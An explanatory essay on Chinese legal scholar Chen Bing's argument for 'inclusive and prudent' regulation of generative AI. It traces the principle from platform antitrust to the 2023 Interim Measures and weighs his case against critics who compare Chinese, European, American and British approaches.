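# Chen Bing (陈兵) on balancing AI development and safety through inclusive, prudent regulation

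## Who is Chen Bing, and what does "inclusive and prudent regulation" mean?

Chen Bing (陈兵), born in 1980 in Jingzhou, Hubei province, is a Chinese legal scholar who works on competition law and the digital economy. He is a professor at Nankai University's law school in Tianjin and comments regularly in the business press on how China should regulate technology. He argues that rules on artificial intelligence should leave companies room to innovate as long as they meet a minimum standard of safety. This style of regulation is called 包容审慎监管 in Chinese, usually translated as "inclusive and prudent regulation". It is a government principle several years older than ChatGPT, which Chen interprets in his own way.

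His main field is what Chinese universities call economic law (经济法), roughly the law of how the state regulates markets, including antitrust. Nankai University's law school profile, *Chen Bing* (2021), also lists comparative law and the challenges that big data and AI pose for both fields. At the time, he headed the school's economic law department and its Competition Law Research Centre. He had seen 28 graduate students through their degrees at Jilin University and 15 at Nankai, which suggests he spent a fair part of his career at Jilin before moving to Nankai.

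Chen writes for a general audience mainly through 法经兵言, his column for the financial news organisation Yicai (第一财经). The column's title is a pun that combines 法 (law), 经 (economics), 兵 (the "Bing" of his own name) and 言 (words). A recent instalment, Chen and Xu (2026), *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, published on 28 September 2026, discusses AI in the courts. Its byline lists him as director of the Competition Law Centre, vice-dean of the law school and a specially appointed researcher at a national institute for AI strategy (中国新一代人工智能发展战略研究院). "Specially appointed" (特约) normally marks an outside appointment, so the title does not make him a government official. His co-author Xu Qidi is a research assistant at the centre, and so is Dong Siyan, the doctoral student who co-wrote his main 2025 paper on AI. Chen Bing is a common name, shared by an ocean engineer at Dalian University of Technology.

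### A phrase from the years of shared bicycles

监管 (*jianguan*) means continuing supervision by an authority, 包容 (*baorong*) means to tolerate or make room for, and 审慎 (*shenshen*) means careful. The translation "inclusive" is slightly misleading because it suggests the inclusion of disadvantaged groups, whereas the officials who use the phrase mean tolerance towards new kinds of business. Qi and Liu (2024) use "accommodative and prudential" in the English abstract of *人工智能产业的包容审慎监管*. That is closer to the Chinese, though "prudential" faintly suggests bank supervision.

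The word "careful" is ambiguous, since a regulator can be careful not to let a danger through or careful not to interfere too early. Liu Quan, an administrative lawyer at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, addresses this in Liu (2022), *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, an article on the principle's legal logic. On his reading, inclusiveness requires the government to give a new business time to develop and room for trial and error. Prudence requires it to step in at the right moment and in proportion to the risk to the public. He rejects both "develop first, regulate later" and the reverse order, arguing that the rules should take shape while the industry grows.

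The idea is a few months older than its name. In May 2016, Liu recounts, the State Council, China's cabinet, told departments to "explore prudent regulation" of the sharing economy and other new internet businesses. Where officials could not yet tell how a business would turn out, they were to monitor it and let it grow; where the latent risk was large, they were to tighten supervision. The full phrase followed in January 2017, in an opinion on new sources of growth from the State Council's General Office (2017), whose drafters complained that the rules in some parts of the economy no longer suited the way those parts were developing. That June, Premier Li Keqiang took the phrase to the Summer Davos forum. In the speech, which Huanqiu (2017) printed, Li credited inclusive and prudent regulation with the fast, healthy growth of e-commerce, mobile payment and shared bicycles. (He also spoke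 at length about "inclusive growth", using the same Chinese word, which cannot have helped the translators.)

The phrase then spread through official documents. Xinhua (2019), in *国办印发指导意见 促进平台经济规范健康发展*, reported that the General Office had issued guidance on the platform economy in August 2019, calling on departments to carry out and improve inclusive and prudent regulation. In the same year the State Council (2019) told officials to shift resources from approving businesses before they start to supervising them once they are running. In a passage that Liu quotes, it also told officials to set an "observation period" for businesses they could not yet judge, and not to ban such businesses outright or leave them alone. Jilin province had already tried something similar in 2018, observing new companies in new industries for one to two years. The policy became law on 1 January 2020, when the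 Regulation on Optimising the Business Environment took effect. Article 55 requires government departments to apply inclusive and prudent regulation to new technologies, industries and business models.

The approach has had mixed results in the cases Liu describes. When WeChat was young, people worried about speech, payments and small traders on the app, and the government chose to "take a look" before writing rules. Liu thinks this helped the business around it to grow quickly. Regulators were just as patient with peer-to-peer lending, in which websites match private lenders with borrowers. The first Chinese platform opened in 2007, the industry grew wildly with little oversight, and a wave of failures in 2018 left investors with heavy losses. The principle also did not prevent outright bans. In 2017, the year the phrase entered official use, seven government bodies ordered an immediate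 end to initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raise money by selling digital tokens. Liu doubts that a total ban was the best answer, because countries such as Germany and Singapore sort such offerings by type.

These cases are difficult because the principle contains no test. Under Article 55, officials must leave new businesses enough room to develop, but Liu observes that nobody has an objective measure of "enough". He adds that officials who expect blame after an accident will often prefer to over-regulate. We therefore learn little from a Chinese scholar's endorsement of inclusive and prudent regulation unless we also know whether the scholar favors lighter or stricter regulation in doubtful cases.

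### From internet businesses to generative AI

China extended the principle to generative AI through the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), dated 10 July 2023 and effective from 15 August. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the measures jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries for technology, industry and public security. Under Article 3, the state gives equal weight to development and security, combines promoting innovation with governance by law, and applies "inclusive and prudent" and "classified and graded" supervision to generative AI services.

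In an English preprint, *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development* (2025), Chen presents inclusive and prudent regulation as one of the principles of the Interim Measures and then asks how regulators should apply it. He already knew the principle from his work on internet platforms. Qi and Liu, who approach the subject from economics, also recommend it for the AI industry, with trial schemes and risk grades to put it into practice.

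One sentence of Article 3 contains several official terms, and Chen uses all of them. "Development and security" (发展与安全) is the standard formula for the idea that economic growth and safety must advance together. The Chinese word 安全 covers both "security", as in national security, and "safety", as in a safe machine. English readers have to tell from context which one a Chinese author means, and often it is both. Chen's definition of the term for AI includes leaks of personal data, the system's spread of "dangerous social information", and the protective duties of companies and the state. The Interim Measures follow the formula. Article 6 promotes shared computing power and public training data, and Article 4 forbids output that endangers national security.

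The two halves of the formula may not carry equal weight in practice. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, noted that "development" consistently comes first in the policy statements around the Measures, and that it gets more emphasis in the final text than in the April draft. They also cite the jurist Wang Liming, who sees falling behind technologically as the greatest danger to China. If he is right, slow development is itself a security problem, and the formula favours growth even more.

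"Agile governance" (敏捷治理) means regulation that officials review and adjust continually as a technology changes. The making of the Interim Measures is a good example. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Its leadership approved the revised text on 23 May, and the text was published in mid-July, whereas a statute of the National People's Congress can take years. Zou and Zhang point out that Chinese lawmakers often use "interim" rules to try out an approach before committing to a higher-level law, which leaves a patchwork of overlapping rules in the meantime.

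"Classified and graded supervision" (分类分级监管) means that the strictness of the rules depends on the type of service and its level of risk. The State Administration for Market Regulation drafted such a scheme for internet companies in October 2021. Under its *Guidelines for Internet Platform Categorization and Grading (Draft for Comment)* (2021), officials would sort platforms by sector and function, then grade them by scale and impact. In their column on the courts, Chen and Xu apply the method to judicial AI, which they want graded by its use and its effect on the parties. They argue that software may search, summarise and propose options, but that its output must never be the sole or decisive basis for a judgment.

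### What the Interim Measures require of providers

The Measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. A company that does so is a "provider", even if it only supplies the model through a programming interface. The Measures do not cover companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

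Under the text that the Cyberspace Administration published, a provider training a model must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and work to improve the data's accuracy and diversity. If people label the data, the provider must give them clear rules and training and check samples of their work. Once the service is running, the provider has the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, which is heavier than a host's. It must keep users' inputs confidential, label generated images and video, take steps against excessive dependence among minors, and run a complaints channel. When it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities.

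Article 4 limits what the services may produce. Some of the limits are political. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion or separatism. Others, such as the duty to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age or health, are more familiar abroad. The article also bans using an advantage in algorithms, data or platforms for monopolistic conduct or unfair competition, a subject within Chen's specialism.

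Article 17 requires a security assessment and the filing of algorithms with the authorities in advance only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", in the wording of Chen's preprint. These are services that could sway opinion or help to mobilise people. This is a simple, two-tier form of graded supervision. None of the 24 articles ties a duty to how capable a model is. Inspectors may ask any provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. For breaches, the authorities apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

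### Innovation as the main line, safety as the bottom line

A phrase from Chen's paper on the market for general-purpose large models, which serve as a base for many applications, sums up his position. In *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, Chen and Dong (2025) call for governance "以创新为主线、以安全为底线", with innovation as the main line and safety as the bottom line. The "main line" runs through the whole policy, while the "bottom line" is a minimum that no one may go below, not a final result as in English. Where Article 3 gives development and security equal weight, Chen and Dong give them different roles, with innovation setting the direction and safety the limit. They consider large models to be at an early stage that calls for a looser environment, and they want any grading of risks to be continually reassessed so that fixed rules do not constrain the industry. This gives developers the benefit of the doubt,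 but within limits, since Chen and Dong also call on antitrust authorities to act before dominant companies have closed the market.

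## How did his view move from platforms to generative AI?

Before he turned to generative AI, Chen took part in a debate over how far the state should make internet platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent open up to their rivals. He brought most of his tools from that debate to his work on AI. Over the same years, he wrote increasingly about the drawbacks of strict regulation.

### The campaign against large platforms

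For a long time, inclusive and prudent regulation of internet companies meant hardly any antitrust enforcement. Gao Wei, in *平台监管的新公用事业理论*, an article on regulating platforms as public utilities, says China had taken this approach ever since its antitrust law came in. That changed at the end of 2020, when the government began a campaign to strengthen antitrust and stop the "disorderly expansion of capital". In April 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for forcing merchants to stay off competing sites ("choose one of two", 二选一). Angela Huyue Zhang (2021), in *Agility Over Stability*, blames such reversals on a political system in which the top leaders hold the power but chronically lack information, so that policy swings between very lax and very harsh enforcement. The official slogan did not change during the campaign. Liu finds "inclusive and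 prudent" in a Party plan of January 2021 and again in the five-year plan that March.

There is little record of what Chen thought before the campaign. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *常态化监管下平台互联互通的实施路向*, cite a 2020 article of his for the point that industry associations should help govern platforms. The citation does not show whether he thought enforcement was too weak at the time.

He did support the campaign afterwards. In an English-language column that September, Chen (2022) credited better antitrust law and "strong regulation" since the end of 2020 with keeping the platform economy stable and healthy. He praised the platform antitrust guidelines of 7 February 2021 as the world's first government document specifically on competition between digital platforms. In another column, in *Antitrust Regulation Insight*, Chen and Fu listed the abuses they thought justified antitrust action, including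 forced exclusivity, platforms favouring their own products, and the monopolisation of data.

### Who gains when the walls come down?

His most detailed platform paper of that period is more cautious than the column. In *数字经济领域数据要素优化配置的法治进路*, Chen and Lin (2022) attack the "walled gardens" in which a platform controls which apps, pages and services its users can reach. They cite WeChat, which blocked links to Feiliao, a social app from its rival ByteDance. The official remedy was "interconnection" (互联互通), which meant letting users move freely and data flow safely between platforms.

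Chen and Lin compare a market of closed platforms with one of interconnected platforms. Interconnection would help merchants, who could sell on several platforms at once, and small platforms, which would get data and customers they cannot reach now. Consumers who care about privacy might lose, since more companies would hold their data. Large platforms would probably lose too, because rivals could use an audience they had paid to build. Interconnection therefore fails the Pareto standard that Chen and Lin apply, under which a change is an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses.

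This is a very strict test, and almost any measure against a dominant company would fail it. The usual alternative, the Kaldor-Hicks standard, only requires total gains to exceed total losses. Chen and Lin prefer the stricter test because companies are more likely to cooperate with a reform that leaves none of them worse off. They also use the result to identify who needs protection or compensation before platforms open up. They still want interconnection, but step by step, and they reject a "one-size-fits-all" (一刀切) order for every platform to open up.

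They argue that competition law mostly acts after the event, and that without rules that apply earlier, some harm done with data and algorithms may be impossible to repair. Chen makes the same argument about AI three years later.

### "Normalised" supervision

On 29 April 2022 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making body, called for an end to the platform campaign and a move to "normalised supervision" (常态化监管). Chen and Zhang point out that the main policy documents that followed repeated the term without explaining it, so the two offered a definition. Under their definition, normalised supervision is permanent, follows clear legal rules, and targets particular kinds of conduct by particular kinds of company, whereas a campaign is concentrated, driven by policy and temporary. Companies should be able to tell in advance where the "red lines" are, and officials should avoid "false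 positives", which means condemning harmless conduct.

By then Chen was also arguing, with Zhang, that the campaign had damaged confidence and slowed the platforms' growth, though they granted that it had cleared up much of the disorder in the market. According to figures they cite from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, the number of internet platforms worth more than a billion dollars fell by 15 in a year, and their market value fell by 21.2%. These figures are weak evidence of the campaign's effect, because Chen and Zhang don't separate it from other causes of falling share prices. They also attribute the declines to a campaign of "2019–2021", although they elsewhere date its start to the end of 2020.

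In the paper, Chen and Zhang want regulators to examine some leading platforms' recommendation algorithms, and their rules on access for outside software, before any harm occurs. If a platform stays out of this process and later refuses to correct its conduct, the penalties could include fines, a ban on the business or even a break-up. They add that officials must first check whether the review standards would themselves distort competition. They also doubt that China should copy the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which places standing duties on the largest platforms, because Chinese platforms are younger and still well behind the American and European leaders.

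Chen and Zhang want supervision to make development the "main line" of interconnection and safety its "bottom line", nearly the formula Chen would use for large models in 2025. In their conclusion, they also ask how far the government should go in regulating generative AI. They leave the question open, but warn that companies must not use "pseudo-innovation" as cover for ignoring ethical and legal risks.

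### From data to models

Data links the two subjects. In *Legal Practices and Development Direction for Anti-Monopoly Supervision of Data in China*, Chen and Liu (2023) called data a "key parameter of competition" between platform companies. In July 2024, Chen and Chen (2024) dealt with AI directly in *China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence*. They covered ethics, liability and data security as well as competition, and they already wanted the law to balance fair competition against encouraging innovation. They also approved of the Interim Measures because the measures regulate in advance.

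Competition became the main subject in the 2025 paper on general-purpose large models. Chen and Dong compare the kind of "ecosystem" that grew up around platforms and their data with the kind that is forming around large models. They use "ecosystem" to mean a group of companies and products that depend on one another.

| | Data-driven platforms | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Acquiring and processing data | Technology, uses and cooperation along the supply chain |
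| Participants | Data suppliers, labelling companies, cloud platforms, users who hold data | Model developers, hardware makers, application developers, regulators |
| Cooperation | Sharing and trading data | Open-sourcing technology, fine-tuning models, adapting them to particular fields |
| Aim | Improve an existing business | Build a base that whole industries can use |
| Path to value | Data, then better algorithms, then sales | Base model, then industry applications, then a larger ecosystem |

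To prove abuse of dominance in China, the authorities normally have to define a market and show that the company dominates it. Chen and Dong argue that a model company's strength may come from the whole chain, from chips to finished applications, rather than from any single market. If so, its share of one market is a poor measure of its power.

Chen and Dong also argue that large platforms start with an advantage because they already have years of user data, the money and staff to train models, and many services of their own in which to use them. They expect these advantages to carry over quickly to the model market, and they point to Google, which uses its Gemini models to strengthen its search and cloud businesses.

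The mechanism is plausible, but the paper contains no measurements of market power among Chinese model companies, and one of its own examples counts against it. Chen and Dong credit DeepSeek with sharply cutting the cost of training and running models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so a newcomer with no platform behind it can evidently become a leading developer. This makes a takeover by the established platforms look less certain, though the argument could still hold because a platform may control how people get to use a model.

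### Where competition could fail

Chen and Dong look for risks at three layers of the industry. The bottom layer, infrastructure, supplies data, computing power and networks, and a company there could keep essential data from its rivals. Chen and Dong cite what they call China's first antitrust case over financial data, decided in Shanghai in 2024. Ningbo Senpu, which had exclusive rights to sell a broker's real-time bond trading data, set a minimum purchase of 700,000 yuan and so made customers buy more than they needed. The case did not involve AI, and the authorities dealt with it under existing law, but a supplier of training data could do the same.

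In the middle layer, where companies develop the models, Chen and Dong worry that a developer could release its model openly, attract other companies to build on it, and then close off access once it dominates the market. They do not name a company that has done this.

The top layer consists of the applications that people use. The risk there is tying, for instance when a manufacturer installs its own AI app on its devices and buyers cannot get the device without it. Even so, Chen and Dong consider this layer fairly competitive. Its more common problem is many near-identical products, such as marketing-copy generators and customer-service bots. They would therefore vary the duties by market and use industry-specific regulation only where a structural monopoly requires prompt action.

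### Antitrust before the harm

Chen and Dong want antitrust measures that are "mainly preventive", so that authorities can act in time. They would start with market studies, modelled on a British law in force since 1 January 2025. The law allows the Competition and Markets Authority to investigate whether a company has "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. A company with this status can also face binding rules on its conduct, but Chen and Dong borrow mainly the investigation. The Chinese authorities would first study key resources such as data and computing power, then assess the position of some model developers. They would also monitor warning signs, such as prices that move together.

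Chinese companies have to report a merger in advance if their turnover is high enough. Chen and Dong object that the developer of a free, open-source model may have little turnover, however important its technology is. They want reviewers to also consider how much data a deal would combine and how much computing infrastructure the merged company would control. The companies could defend the deal by promising to open-source core algorithms or give outsiders access to their models.

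This solves only part of the problem, because better review criteria do not help with deals that nobody has to report. Some companies also form partnerships without merging. Wang (2026), in *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管*, cites Microsoft, which invested more than 13 billion dollars in OpenAI without taking a controlling stake. Wang thinks such arrangements make it easier to avoid merger review.

The last tool is the essential-facilities test, under which a company that controls something its rivals cannot do without may have to share it on reasonable terms. In 2023, Chen and Zhang noted that scholars disagreed about using it on platforms, with some fearing that it would discourage innovation, and recommended deciding case by case. Chen and Dong are readier to use it. They suggest that the authorities apply it to large models when assessing dominance, so that the analysis does not depend on market share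 alone. A dominant company whose model had become a basic tool for many industries would then have to accept some public duties, such as opening up data. But Chen and Dong oppose forcing every developer to open-source its model, because companies build models to make a profit.

Chen and Dong reconcile this much early intervention with a lenient stance by arguing that antitrust enforcement mostly remedies harm already done, so inclusive regulation also needs industry-specific rules and an industrial policy that does not shut out competitors. On this view, the leniency is for the industry as a whole, including companies that have yet to enter it, and early action against a dominant company can serve that purpose.

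This answer is coherent, but it works better for some of the tools than for others. A market study places little burden on a developer. A duty to share data, or a condition on a merger, could be a heavy burden, and China's AI industry depends partly on research by the companies most likely to face one. Chen and Dong observe that the current rules set no measurable threshold for when a concentration of data should trigger a review, but do not propose one. Without a threshold, regulators could use the same principle to justify either waiting or stepping in early.

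### Wang Lei's alternative

Wang, who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, starts from much the same diagnosis as Chen. Wang also divides the industry into three layers and wants market studies, and calls for "moderate prevention" of monopoly risks instead of their strict elimination. But under Wang's "cooperative supervision", the large technology companies would do much of the supervising themselves. Each would set up an antitrust compliance committee to check new products for barriers to rivals, set fair terms for access to the company's models, and audit its algorithms for signs that they favour its own services.

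The antitrust authority would supervise companies from outside. It could let them test products in a regulatory sandbox, which is a limited, supervised trial, and those that passed could use the result as evidence of compliance. If the authority suspected an abuse, it would normally send the company a reminder first, then summon it for a talk. It would open a formal case if that failed or if it already had preliminary evidence of a violation.

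Wang's reason is that the companies understand their systems better than any official does. That is probably true, but Wang also calls large technology companies the only source of monopoly risk in generative AI, and a company that profits from shutting out rivals has little reason to report itself. The threat of sanctions helps only if the authority can find what the committee missed. Chen and Dong avoid some of this difficulty by having the authority make the first assessment, but their approach relies more on officials who may not understand the technology.

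Chen does not oppose self-regulation in principle. In *Demand Created by the Growing Digital Economy for Innovations in Regulation*, Chen (2022) proposed a government-led system in which companies, consumers and social organisations would all take part. Wang gives companies more of the work than Chen does.

### What changed between 2022 and 2025

In the papers of 2022, 2023 and 2025, Chen distrusted purely after-the-fact enforcement and preferred to fit duties to the type of company or market. In 2022 he wanted to get data out of walled gardens, and by 2025 he was also worried about chips, cloud computing, skilled staff and access to models. His tone changed too. He praised strong regulation in the September 2022 column, weighed its costs in the 2023 paper, and in 2025 joined Dong in asking for a looser environment for large models. He described the "main line" as development in 2023 and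 as innovation in 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this was a change of mind, because official policy turned in the same direction in April 2022, and that December the Party leadership promised to support platform companies. Chen's warning against forcing every platform to open up may not have come before the April turn. He and Lin submitted their paper in January 2022, but the version published in June cites a government document from March, so they were still revising it that spring.

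## Why does he think heavy regulation would hurt Chinese AI?

Chen's case against heavy regulation is spread across three papers. He argues, roughly, that the industry is young, so detailed rules written now would soon be out of date. Complying with them would also take money and staff away from research. China would then fall further behind the leading countries, and those countries would write the rules that everyone else has to follow.

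### The steps of the argument

In 2025, Chen and Dong described general-purpose models as still spreading through the economy, with companies still looking for ways to make money from them. They argue that regulators who fix a rigid framework at this stage tend to transplant rules from older industries or rely too heavily on "negative lists" of forbidden conduct, and that the rules then no longer match the technology. In *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development*, a preprint he posted in February 2025, Chen had similarly wanted legislation to proceed gradually, on the basis of clear information and sufficient evidence.

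In the preprint, Chen supports ex-ante review (checks before release) for some services, but he also warns that if the review covers too much, it will raise companies' costs and slow their research and training. In 2024 Chen and Chen repeated the warning almost word for word. They added that very strict duties to prevent harm could stifle innovation, and that excessive demands for transparency could weaken the incentive to develop new algorithms. One reason, given in the preprint, is that forced disclosure can expose trade secrets, so Chen approves of the confidentiality duty that the final Interim Measures placed on inspectors.

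The most concrete example is China's privacy rules for apps, which do not let a company collect personal information merely to improve its service or develop new products. Chen and Chen point out that this restriction protects users but also limits the data available for training AI. They do not say whether privacy or AI training should take priority.

The final step in Chen's argument, made in the preprint, is that China must master the core technologies and get ahead of other countries before its AI governance can "truly develop independently". Chen and Dong describe China's dependence on others, writing that most of its high-performance computing uses imported chips, that developers around the world build on European and American open-source models, and that the main regulatory frameworks are Western too. They complain that the G7 countries still write the core rules.

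The argument is weakest on China's international influence. Chen and Dong attribute China's weak voice to imported chips, limited participation in international bodies and slow updates to its own laws, not to heavy regulation. They even fault the Antitrust Law and the Interim Measures for being too general, with no detailed list of prohibited conduct. They consider the EU weaker than the United States and China in innovation and applications, yet they say its risk categories have become a global standard. This suggests that a government can gain influence by legislating early, even without a leading industry.

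### Europe, America and Britain

The preprint compares three foreign approaches. Its newest references date from mid-2023, and it treats the EU's AI Act as a bill, so the comparison reflects Chen's views around the time the Interim Measures came out. Parts of the comparison were out of date when he posted the preprint.

Chen calls the European Union strict because its bill sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, banned some uses at the top level and put detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. He thinks this restricts developers too much, and he cites the view of Zeng Xiong and colleagues that it would make AI companies' costs in Europe too high. Their article dates from 2022, before anyone had to comply with the law. Chen also has nearly the opposite complaint, that the rules might not work very well because providers would assess their own high-risk systems without an outside check.

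Chen describes the United States as intervening only when necessary. The White House's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights listed five non-binding principles, including safe systems and freedom from algorithmic discrimination. A draft memorandum from January 2020 gave preference to non-regulatory measures. Chen objects that this approach relies on local policy and companies' self-discipline, with no guarantee that anyone will follow the principles.

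Britain looked for a middle way in a March 2023 white paper that set out principles but imposed no specific new duties. Chen grants that this approach is flexible, but he finds its scope unclear. He also thinks judging risk case by case is either unworkable or extremely expensive, because regulators would have to watch so closely.

The same objection applies to his own proposals. Chen and Dong want regulators to reassess risks continually, which also requires close observation, and "inclusive and prudent" is no more precise than the British principles.

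Chen regards all three approaches as reasonable choices for the places that made them. He expected the strict and permissive models to converge, and for a while he seemed right. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a few weeks before Chen posted the preprint. The EU adopted the AI Act in May 2024. The act entered into force that August and applies in stages over three years.

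In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how Chinese AI rules balance regulation and innovation, Kawashima (2025) of Kobe University sees the gap between Europe and America becoming clearer. Kawashima thinks China has borrowed details from the EU, such as graded supervision, but is closer to the American approach in putting development first. Chen and Dong (2025) update Chen's account, describing the American approach as innovation first and the European one as ethics first. They note that the US government was supporting its technology giants while tightening controls on chip exports.

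### The draft that the regulators softened

Chen's best evidence comes from China. The preprint cites two newspaper columns he published in April 2023 to support the objection that that month's draft of the Interim Measures put too much responsibility on providers.

Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be true and accurate. Chen explains that a model cannot tell truth from falsehood as a person can, so a provider could comply only by having people check the output. That would slow the service, annoy users and cost a great deal. Kawashima adds that the draft, read strictly, would have banned all hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model presents as fact. The final text only asks providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable.

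The draft also gave providers three months after learning of unlawful output to retrain the model so that it would not produce the same content again. The final Measures still require a correction but set no deadline. Chen says the drafters dropped the provision because it was unworkable. He had some reservations about its removal and wanted regulators to add a way to check that a correction had worked, such as retesting the model.

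The final Interim Measures also ask providers to improve the accuracy of their training data, whereas the draft required them to guarantee it. The final text also added an exemption for research and internal use. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, thought this greatly lightened the burden on companies developing models.

Removing real-name registration may have been a smaller concession than it looked, because Kawashima points out that the Cybersecurity Law probably still requires it. Abiri and Huang (2023) count the removal as a clear win for technology companies and privacy advocates in *A Red Flag?*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s digest.

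Kawashima attributes the reversal to pressure from industry and from officials who favoured development. About two weeks after the draft was released, Baidu vice-president Wu Mengyi told a conference that the accuracy requirement conflicted with how the technology works. On 28 April the Politburo called for attention to general-purpose AI and an "innovation ecosystem", and only then mentioned risk. The Cyberspace Administration had also issued the draft alone, while the final text had co-signatories.

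All this is good evidence that the draft contained duties companies could not perform. It is weaker evidence about whether heavy rules slow AI down, because the draft never took effect.

### Bell Labs and open-source models

Chen and Dong cite the breakup of AT&T as a case in which the state did intervene. AT&T's monopoly earned steady profits, and the company spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on Bell Labs, where researchers developed the transistor and the laser. An antitrust settlement split AT&T into eight companies in 1984. Bell Labs' research budget then fell sharply and, according to Chen and Dong, basic technology for the information industry advanced more slowly. They conclude that intervention can restore competition quickly but still weaken innovation.

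The AT&T break-up is a weaker example than it appears. The only source they cite is the 1982 court decision, which contains no evidence of what happened to research afterwards. They count what Bell Labs lost but not what AT&T's new competitors contributed. AT&T was also a heavily regulated monopoly when its researchers invented the transistor, so the same history could support an argument for regulation. In 2023, Chen himself had listed break-ups among the possible penalties for platforms.

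Chen and Dong use similar reasoning against forced open-sourcing, which they think would take away the profit that developers work for. They support voluntary open-sourcing and want public funding and industry standards to encourage it. They also recognise that a company may open its model to win market share. Chinese developers have released many of their strongest models by choice, so openness and profit can evidently go together, but we do not know how these companies would behave if they were forced to open their models.

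### Reasoning without measurements

None of the three papers measures the effects of regulation, such as what a security assessment costs, how long it delays a release, or how many projects companies have abandoned because of one. Chen does word his claim cautiously, saying that review "may" slow development if its scope is wrong.

Figures from other sources suggest that the existing rules did not delay the major companies much. Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 11 companies received approval on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. By January 2024, more than 40 models and applications had approval. Lawyers told her that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office. Kawashima counts 302 registered services by the end of 2024.

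Baidu's founder, Robin Li, counted 238 Chinese large language models in January 2024, so most had not been approved. Many may not have needed approval because they were not open to the public, but some may have been waiting for it.

Chen also suggests in the preprint that enough computing power could greatly reduce the risks of generative AI, because developers could then train models and apply human standards on a larger scale. This is partly plausible, since testing and safety training both use computing power. But making models more capable also uses computing power, and Chen says in the same paper that AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more general. Extra computing power would not settle the copyright disputes he lists among the risks. It might also strengthen the technology giants because, as he notes, few companies can afford to train large models.

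By 2025, unused computing capacity was a problem as well as supply. Chen and Dong report that China's 87 monitored AI computing centres were running at only about 30% of capacity. They blame industrial policy that ignored competition, so in this case the waste came from state support rather than restrictions.

### Is China still behind?

Chen Bing states in the preprint that Chinese generative AI lags, and he attributes the worldwide boom essentially to computing power. Chen Yongwei argues in *超越 ChatGPT* (2023), the article Chen Bing cites for the lag, that computing power and data contributed to the boom but better algorithms mattered most. DeepSeek cut costs through changes in architecture and engineering, which fits Chen Yongwei's explanation better.

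The gap is now small. Kawashima notes that observers already rated DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as comparable to OpenAI's o1. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate how far models with downloadable weights trail closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The estimate doesn't compare countries directly, but it gives a rough idea of how far China trails the leading closed models because those models are American.

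China narrowed the gap while its providers had to pass security assessments and police their output. Chen could reply that it did so because regulators had softened the draft rules, and the evidence here doesn't rule that out. But an argument for leniency based on China being far behind is much weaker than it was in 2023.

### Too lenient, or deliberately slow?

Zhang agrees that Chinese regulation is light. She expects this to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but worries about the longer term. The state invests in AI, supplies it with data and buys its products, so it has little reason to regulate strictly. The Interim Measures don't cover business tools, internal use or research. The security assessments mainly cover content, and ethics reviews rely on institutions to police themselves. Fierce competition also pushes companies to neglect safety.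 If accidents follow, she expects the government to act forcefully but late, as she thinks it did over Covid-19 and the energy crisis of 2021.

Zhang also thinks leniency can hurt the industry itself. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image that a user had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the judge said such recognition would encourage people to create with AI. Zhang fears that a flood of AI-generated material would discourage human creators and so reduce the supply of good training data for developers.

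Abiri and Huang read the same Measures as an attempt to slow generative AI for domestic political reasons. They note that under Chinese law, "effective measures" are usually judged by their results, and that the Measures contain no exemption for a provider that took reasonable care. If they are right, the softened accuracy duty is harsher than Chen thinks. They welcome the slowdown because it might ease an international race in which developers put speed before safety.

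The quick approvals fit Zhang's reading better, and even Abiri and Huang describe how far regulators relaxed the draft. But the rules on content stayed strict. Kawashima describes a February 2024 technical document that bars developers from training on a data source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful information. Regulators can be strict about political content and lenient about most other risks, which would explain why these readings differ.

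Chen's papers partly answer Zhang. In the preprint, he wants regulators to act in time to prevent large-scale social risks and irreversible damage. Chen and Chen call on regulators to identify and track risks early, and they consider outside ethics reviews more binding than self-assessment. Chen also believes that public distrust holds AI back, so some regulation helps the industry grow. He could reply to Abiri and Huang that a country that slows down will depend on other people's technology and rules.

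The reply to Zhang is incomplete because Chen asks lawmakers both to wait for sufficient evidence and to prevent irreversible damage. With a new kind of accident, there may not be sufficient evidence until the damage happens, and Chen does not say which demand should take priority in that case.

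## Which rules does he want, and where does he draw the safety line?

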